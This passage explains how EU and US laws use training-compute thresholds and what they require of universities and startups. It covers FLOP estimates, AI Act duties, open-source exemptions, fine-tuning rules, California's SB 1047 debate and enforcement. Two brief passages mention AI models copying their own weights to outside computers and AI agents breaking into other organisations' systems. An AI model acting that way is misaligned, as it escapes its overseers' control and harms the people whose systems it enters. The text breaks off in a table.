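# Do training-compute thresholds and reporting duties hold back academic and startup AI research?

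## What is a training-compute threshold, and which laws use one?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law or official guidance places extra duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Computation here means the arithmetic that computers do to train the model. The duties include documentation, safety measures and reports to the authorities. The European Union has two such thresholds, and California, New York and Illinois share a third, higher one.

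According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, lawmakers first built the EU's AI Act around AI systems and the contexts in which people use them. After ChatGPT and similar models appeared midway through the negotiations, lawmakers added a second set of rules for the models themselves, sorted by training compute. Whether such rules burden universities, open-source projects and startups depends first on how much compute those developers use to train their models.

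### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small model has around a billion of them. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion. During training, the model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each step. Software measures how far the predictions were from the real text and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats with new batches of text, for trillions of tokens in the largest models.

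Nearly all the computation in training a model is multiplication and addition. One such step, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training. (The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.) A similar-looking unit, FLOP/s, means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. The thresholds apply to the total, so a slow computer could pass any of them if it ran for long enough. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, a hundred times as much as 10^23.

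Nobody counts the operations one by one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study that outside experts wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describe two ways to estimate them. The first starts from the design of the model. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to shift the parameters costs about twice as much again, another four. Hence:

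training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If a model uses only part of its network to process each token, only the "active" parameters count, meaning those used for a given token.

For Llama 3.1 405B, with roughly 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, but used passages of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of the training. A detailed count that includes this computation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula is about 6% too low. Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold in the American laws.

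Erben and colleagues guess that one late stage of Llama's training, in which the model learns from example answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 1% of Llama's total training compute, but more than three times the EU's lower threshold of 10^23.

The second method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP/s. These chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, and about 134 days at 20%.

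The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, reads the Act. They include a much smaller example, an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. If each chip has a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and utilisation is 50%, the training used about 10^23 FLOP. A hundred A100s would take twelve weeks to do this.

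Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. The Commission's other examples include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower EU threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

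According to earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues, the two estimation methods agree closely when a developer discloses all the inputs, and their results differ by at most a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of them. The Commission accepts a developer's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size could determine whether a startup near a threshold falls above or below it, but it matters little to a university group using a tenth of the threshold amount.

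There is less agreement on which computation to include in the total than on how to count it. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities: the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the generation of synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues leaned towards leaving synthetic data out, because a developer can reuse it for other models and an auditor can hardly trace where it came from. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. Neither total includes exploratory experiments that only teach the researchers something. This exclusion matters particularly to academic groups, because a laboratory that trains a hundred small models to test an idea need not add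 their computation together.

### Why lawmakers count computation

The JRC study gives four reasons for regulating by training compute. One is that compute tracks capability. The study reproduces a comparison of 231 language models in which those with more training compute predicted text better, though it acknowledges that compute is a poor guide to any single skill. Another reason is that a developer can calculate compute before release, and even before training, because the first formula needs only the planned sizes of the model and dataset. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins.

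Outsiders could also check the figure, because a cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without needing to see the customer's code or data. For now this is mostly a possibility, because it remains unclear whether the AI Act gives the authorities a right to cloud companies' records.

The remaining reason is cost. More operations take more chip-hours, which cost money, so a developer that crosses a high threshold must have a large budget. Regulation by compute therefore falls, in the study's words, on "the most resourced actors". If that is right, a threshold protects small developers by design, and the complaint that it holds them back is mostly mistaken.

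The argument works only if the threshold is high enough, as its proponents acknowledge. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold that catches a broad range of models could impede market access and innovation, especially for research institutions and smaller developers. They want the rules to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models, so they recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations. The cost argument also applies only to developers directly subject to the duties. A university that stays below every threshold may still be affected by rules on the companies whose models it uses.

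None of this requires the number to measure danger exactly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists "initial filter" first among the functions of such a threshold. Heim is also an author of the later JRC study, which has the same main title. An initial filter can be rough as long as a more discriminating test follows it.

### The thresholds in law

The oldest threshold in the table below comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some state laws use the same threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later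 fine-tuning. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, California and New York also set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. All three states reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Rule | Threshold | Date | Status in December 2026 |
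|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose AI models | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | July 2025 | Current, but indicative and non-binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | 2024 | In force; duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
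| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | 2025, amended 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | July 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027; safety-framework and audit duties start in January 2028 |

The thresholds differ in legal force as well as in size. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission added the 10^23 FLOP figure later, in guidelines, to give developers a quick test so that they would not have to judge "significant generality" themselves. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model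 can qualify with less than 10^23.

The Act itself presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which brings a stricter set of duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market) may argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and that the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In Illinois, by contrast, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model.

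All of these figures can change. The Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began.

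People who say the thresholds protect small developers can cite the history of the lowest one. The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It then raised the figure to 10^23 because several of its example models below that level came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it judged these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The thresholds in American state laws start a thousand times higher.

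Critics consider compute thresholds a crude way to classify models. CERRE sees sorting models by a single number as a significant departure from the Act's original technology-neutral approach. A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers train on larger clusters. It may even influence developers who stay below it. Erben and colleagues favour thresholds but warn that they could discourage research into promising techniques that currently need a lot of compute.

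## What does the EU AI Act ask of a small developer at each level of compute?

The AI Act puts general-purpose models into two tiers, and a model below 10^23 FLOP normally falls into neither. The duties fall on a model's provider only once the model is on the EU market. The legal definition of a provider, quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, covers models supplied "whether for payment or free of charge" and includes public bodies, so a university can be a provider. A developer outside the EU can also be one if it supplies a model to users in the EU. When several institutions build a model together, the coordinator of the consortium is usually the provider, though this depends on the case.

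| Duty | Below 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 to 10^25, free and open licence | 10^23 to 10^25, other licence | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
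| Public summary of training data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | No | Yes |

### Below 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a doctoral group trains a language model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 6% of the lower threshold. Unless the model is exceptionally versatile, the group has no duties under the general-purpose rules. It can publish the model without notifying the Commission.

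The parameter count might have worried the group, because the Act's preamble treats a model with at least a billion parameters as general-purpose if it was trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission arrived at its threshold of 10^23 FLOP by looking at how much compute developers typically use for models of about that size. In practice, the amount of data is very large, since most of the language models in the Commission's sample had 10 trillion training tokens or more. The doctoral group would need about 17 trillion to cross the threshold. But parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model crosses it. Another model in the sample also has 1 billion parameters, but its developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train it, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

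Some academic models fall outside the rules no matter how much compute they use. A model of the weather or another physical system is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it generates neither language nor pictures and does only one kind of task. The same is true of a model that plays chess or repairs damaged photographs. The 10^23 FLOP threshold therefore concerns groups that train models to generate text, speech, images or video for a wide range of tasks.

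### Between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

Article 53 of the Act gives the provider of a model in this range four duties. It must document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this documentation on request to the authorities, chiefly the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. An annex to the Act lists the minimum content, including the model's architecture, the sources of the training data, the compute used and the energy consumed. The provider must also prepare information on the model's abilities and limits for firms that want to build it into their own products. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of its training content on a form that the AI Office supplies.

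Of these, the copyright duty raises the hardest legal questions. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to mine them for data, unless the rights holder has opted out, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. Providers must explain in their copyright policy how they find and respect such notices. A separate rule lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. It is less clear whether a university can still rely on this research rule once it offers the resulting model to companies.

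A provider writes documentation and a data summary for each model and keeps them up to date, but one copyright policy can cover all its models. The European Commission does not consider a model new when its provider later fine-tunes it, so a university that releases a base model and then a chat version can update those documents instead of writing new ones.

A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign must show how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. For a group without a legal department, signing is probably easier.

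A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of these duties. It does not have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms, and if it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a data summary. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect a published model's weights (the values of its parameters) and architecture, which provides much of the information the documentation would contain. However, published weights reveal little about the training texts or whether the developer respected copyright when collecting them.

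The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms, and may include proportionate safety restrictions. It may not limit use to research, forbid redistribution or require users with very large audiences to get a further licence. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it.

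A startup can sell optional support or a premium version alongside an open model and keep the exemption. It loses the exemption if it gives the model to academics for free but charges businesses, or if the model is available only through the startup's own paid or advertising-funded website.

### When a university publishes its weights

A university that trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven times the lower threshold and a fourteenth of the upper one.

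The university has no duties under the Act while it keeps the model in the laboratory. Article 2 excludes models that exist solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development work on any model before its release to the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exception for research and prototyping.

The European Commission lists the first upload of a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and it treats the uploader, not the repository, as the provider. On this reading, the university becomes a provider on the day it uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face. If it uses an open-source licence, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Otherwise, it must meet all four Article 53 duties.

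There is a good case for the opposite reading. The Act defines supply to the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which does not fit a laboratory posting its results well. On this point the guidelines refer to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. Under the *Blue Guide*, a non-profit body can act commercially, but whether it does depends on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product and with what intentions. The Act's preamble goes further and says that people who develop models for scientific research need not comply with the provider duties, though it encourages them to do so voluntarily. The Commission's reason for raising its threshold to 10^23, that the Act was not meant for academic research models, also supports this reading.

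Whether the Act applies to a university probably depends largely on what it does besides publishing. A group that uploads a model's weights once, so that others can reproduce a paper, has a strong case for being outside the Act. A university that maintains a family of models, updates them regularly and promotes them to companies has a weaker case.

A research-only licence supports the argument that a model's release is not commercial, but it also disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption. If the release is judged commercial anyway, a university has more duties than it would have had under a permissive licence. The guidelines do not resolve this, and in any case only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The cautious course for the 8-billion-parameter model is to use a fully open licence, write the copyright policy and fill in the data form.

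If the university published the model before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission does not expect it to retrain the model where past actions cannot be undone. If information about the training data no longer exists, or would be disproportionately hard to recover, the university can say so in its documentation and explain why.

### Above 10^25 FLOP

Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must meet the duties in Articles 52 and 55 as well as those in Article 53. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run, and the two weeks can begin before training does. The notification can be short, but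 it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold does not need to notify the Commission, but it should keep tracking its compute because later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

Article 55 requires a safety and security staff, so it is much more demanding than Article 53, which mostly requires documents. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. Serious incidents include deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office also counts serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model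 copying its own weights to an outside computer. The risk duties begin with the main training run and last as long as the model is in use.

The Commission has promised "particular consideration" to providers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, which would include a startup entering this tier for the first time. It has also acknowledged that there are still few outside evaluators and that their methods are inconsistent.

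A provider can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof. It must send its arguments with the notification and show that the model does not match the most advanced models. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and strongly advises adding details of the model's size, architecture and data. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still poses systemic risk even with good safeguards. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

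Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the provider. If it accepts the arguments, the systemic-risk duties end then, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment.

This procedure may help a latecomer, because the Commission judges "most advanced" relative to the leading models, so the bar rises as they improve. A startup that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 could point out that the leading models are far more capable than those of 2024, when the threshold became law. Being only slightly above the threshold would also help, since the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it.

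An open-source licence does not reduce a developer's duties at this level. People can examine an open model directly, which can replace documents about it, but releasing a model openly does not test it for dangerous abilities or reduce them. Developers also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. According to the Act's preamble, measures to comply with the Act may be harder to put in place after an open release, so early notification is especially important for models that developers plan to publish. A non-profit that trained a fully open model with more than 10^25 FLOP would therefore have the same duties as OpenAI or Google.

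### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many startups never train a large model from scratch and instead fine-tune one that another company has released. If every such change made the startup a provider, the Act would cover thousands of firms that have never paid for a large training run. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson justified a lenient rule on these grounds, saying that firms that make small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

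Under that rule, a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a given model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the firm would have to train the whole model on about a third as much data as the original developer did. Orrick notes that the rule applies only to outsiders, so an original developer that fine-tunes its own model remains its provider.

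The one-third rule is only indicative in the guidelines, although the European Commission's FAQ states it as if it were exact. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, a firm could meet that test with less compute, although the guidelines give no example.

A startup that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 1 billion tokens of legal documents uses about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. To become a provider, it would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, over 5,000 times as many. That would take about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold in its own right and more than a small developer could afford.

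The limit falls with the compute used to train the original model, so a developer modifying a smaller model reaches it sooner. A startup that continued training the university's 8-billion-parameter model would reach the limit at 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens, which is still a very large amount of text for fine-tuning. If the startup exceeded the limit, its Article 53 duties would cover only the modification. It would document its own changes and summarise its own data, not the university's.

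If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This is usually lower than the limit based on the original model's actual compute, often by a wide margin. If the university had kept its training details secret, the startup would hit the limit at about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The rule can therefore put a small firm at a disadvantage because of the original developer's secrecy, but this flaw is minor while fine-tuning runs remain far below either figure.

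A firm faces heavier duties if it modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties. If the original took less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, this can happen to a firm that used less than 10^25 FLOP itself. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third limit today, and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" because developers are spending more compute on the later stages of training.

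Two other common practices can keep a startup below the large thresholds. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one and does not have to count the compute that trained the larger model. If a startup fine-tunes a model through another company's online service without holding the weights, the company that controls the weights may count as the modifier instead.

Even if a startup has no provider duties, the Act's separate rules for AI systems apply to any product it sells that is built on the model. Article 53 also entitles the startup to documentation from the model's provider if the model lacks an open-source licence. If that provider breaks the rules, the startup can complain to the AI Office.

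### The threshold that small developers meet first

These cases suggest that the Act affects small developers mainly through its 10^23 FLOP threshold. The university's model is well above that threshold but would need fourteen times as much compute to reach 10^25. The doctoral group and the fine-tuning startup reach neither. Raising the higher threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would change nothing for a university or an ordinary startup, though much of the public argument about the Act concerns that threshold because the heavy duties begin there.

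At the lower threshold, a small developer's duties depend largely on its licence. An open-source group needs a copyright policy and a data summary, while a startup that keeps its weights private must meet all four duties. A well-funded startup that trains near the frontier is an exception, because the position of the 10^25 line matters a great deal to it.

The lower figure is also easier to change, because the Commission can revise its guidelines without amending any law. Such a revision would give a small developer limited protection, since a court would apply the Act's own definition.

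### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. A startup with €2 million in annual sales could in theory be fined more than seven times its sales, though a fine that large is unlikely because the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

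The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative" and sees the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

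In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, says that some makers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its earlier informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

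The copyright requests matter more to small developers than the security questions do. They went to more than 30 companies, a larger group than the makers of the most advanced models, so they probably reached some developers in the lower tier. They also concerned duties that the open-source exemption leaves in place, so an open licence does not protect a developer from the Commission's requests. However, Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and neither Euractiv nor Mätzler mentions a university among them.

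Since then the Commission has focused on large companies. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He was responding to a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. By October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the first test of the rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

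In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, who want the Commission to use its full powers and to check what developers declare about their compute. None of these reports mentions a fine.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

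The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers presented it partly as relief for small firms. It contains a good deal of relief, but nearly all of it concerns AI systems (finished products), especially the "high-risk" systems that people use for purposes such as recruitment or medical diagnosis.

A small firm that sells a high-risk system can now use a simplified form for its technical documentation and simplify parts of its quality management. It also has more time to prepare, because the high-risk duties now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Omnibus extended several such concessions to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Small firms will also have priority if the AI Office sets up an EU-level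 sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing new systems before release. Under the Act's AI literacy duty, firms of every size now have to support their staff's learning but not guarantee a level of knowledge.

The Omnibus changed very little for general-purpose models. It left Articles 51 to 55 as they were, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the four duties in Article 53 and the limits of the open-source exemption, and it kept the research exclusions in Article 2. A startup that trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and keeps the weights private gets no simplified form for its documentation.

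A few of the amendments affect model developers. Developers may now, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health when this is necessary to find and correct harmful bias in a model. The Commission alone now assesses whether a code of practice is adequate, after consulting the member states' representatives, and it can no longer make a code binding on everyone. A startup that builds both a model and a product on top of it will in most cases answer to the AI Office for both, rather than to a national authority for the product.

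The difference in treatment is clearest in the fines. The Act already capped a small firm's fine for breaking most of the rules on AI systems at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, and the Omnibus gave small mid-caps the same protection. The article on fines for general-purpose models has no such cap, and lawmakers did not add one. The startup with €2 million in sales could therefore pay at most €60,000 for breaking the documentation rules with a high-risk product, but in theory up to €15 million for failing to document a model.

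## How do American laws treat universities and startups?

EU law may require a university or startup that trains a language model with 10^24 FLOP to have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois require nothing of that developer, because their threshold is 10^26 operations and they set no duties for models below it. American lawmakers chose this approach after a long debate about small developers, mostly over a California bill that never became law.

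### The 2023 executive order

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or planned to. A company had to report on its training runs, how it protected them from attack, who held the model's weights, how those weights were secured, and what happened when testers tried to make the model do something dangerous. The order did not require companies to get a licence or wait for approval.

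Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was only 10^23, presumably because such a model might help someone design a pathogen.

An academic group with a hundred A100 chips could plausibly have reached the biological threshold. But the order required "companies" to report on models, so a university laboratory was probably exempt while a biotech startup with the same model was not. The startup might have argued that it was exempt too, because the order defined the models it covered as having at least tens of billions of parameters.

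A separate duty applied to anyone, including universities, who owned a computing cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than an academic computing centre has.

The lower threshold for biology disappeared when President Trump revoked the order, and none of the three state laws has a similar one.

### California's vetoed bill

By then California had tried to go further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

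The developer of such a model would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety plan. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

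A firm that fine-tuned a covered model would itself have counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The startup that fine-tunes Llama on legal documents would use about a twelve-thousandth of that compute.

Many academics and investors nevertheless opposed the bill on behalf of small developers. The best-known critic was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose own startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Li (2024) argued against the bill in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, three weeks before it passed. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes her warning that it would "cripple public sector and academic AI research", because academics depend on models that others publish. According to Heise's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*,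 her two main complaints were that developers would be responsible when other people misused their models and that they would need a "kill switch".

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs a fund that builds AI startups, told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but that the bill was not. Other critics thought it would stifle small startups and leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies. Eight members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

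Wiener called it "a light touch, basic safety bill". When opponents warned that companies would leave California, he pointed out that the rules would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based, according to another report in Fortune (2024). Academics were divided too. Bengio (2024), a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, called the bill "technically sound" and expected it to encourage research on AI safety. In response to the worry about small firms, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the law would not apply "at all" to a developer that spent less than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, apart from some whistleblower protections and the rules for owners of very large clusters.

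### Were the objections right?

The bill changed repeatedly during the debate. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists two sets of amendments in June, one in July and two in August, after Li's column appeared. In an early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, a developer's duties depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", even one that would appear only after fine-tuning. The final version required developers to take reasonable care, a familiar standard in American law. It also replaced a proposed Frontier Model Division with a board whose approval was needed for new regulations.

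The final text does not support the claim that the bill would have burdened small developers directly. World Labs would have had to spend more than 40% of all the money it had raised on a single training run before the bill applied to it. According to Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027 but not the $100 million threshold, so models that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the law.

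The objection to the kill switch also does not hold for the version that passed. That version required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled. If a university had downloaded a covered model's weights, the original developer would not have needed a way to shut down the university's copy.

The complaint about liability was stronger. The bill excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. But the developer's safety plan had to consider what might happen after other people modified the model. A company can manage that duty while it keeps its weights private, because it can watch for misuse or withdraw the model. The duty is much harder to meet once the company has published the weights. A cautious company might therefore have stopped publishing its largest models, and universities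 would have lost access to them even though the law did not apply to universities.

Li's strongest argument was thus about the supply of open models rather than paperwork for academics. It is hard to say how much damage the bill would have done, since it never took effect and courts would have had to interpret "reasonable care".

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he found it too broad and wanted a law focused on AI in high-risk settings. He also announced a group of experts, led by Li, to propose guardrails for future legislation.

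### From the veto to SB 53

The experts published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They favoured training compute over other measures of the resources used to develop a model, but recommended combining it with other criteria for most purposes. They were more sceptical of general thresholds based on the developer's size, because a small company can build a powerful model and a large company in another industry may pose little risk. Tests of a model's abilities and evidence of its effects would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but they are harder to apply, and the evidence may arrive late.

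The report also heavily emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this gave Wiener the go-ahead to add similar rules to a new bill. Newsom signed that bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), exactly a year after his veto. It mainly requires developers to publish and report what they are doing, with no ban on risky releases and no shutdown requirement.

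Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and companies under common control with it had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold. In the law's preamble, they wrote that the state wants to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that smaller companies may eventually build dangerous models, and that California may then need another law.

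### What developers owe in the three states

New York and Illinois copied this two-level design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July.

| Duty | Every developer above 10^26 operations | Developers that also have over $500 million in revenue |
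|---|---|---|
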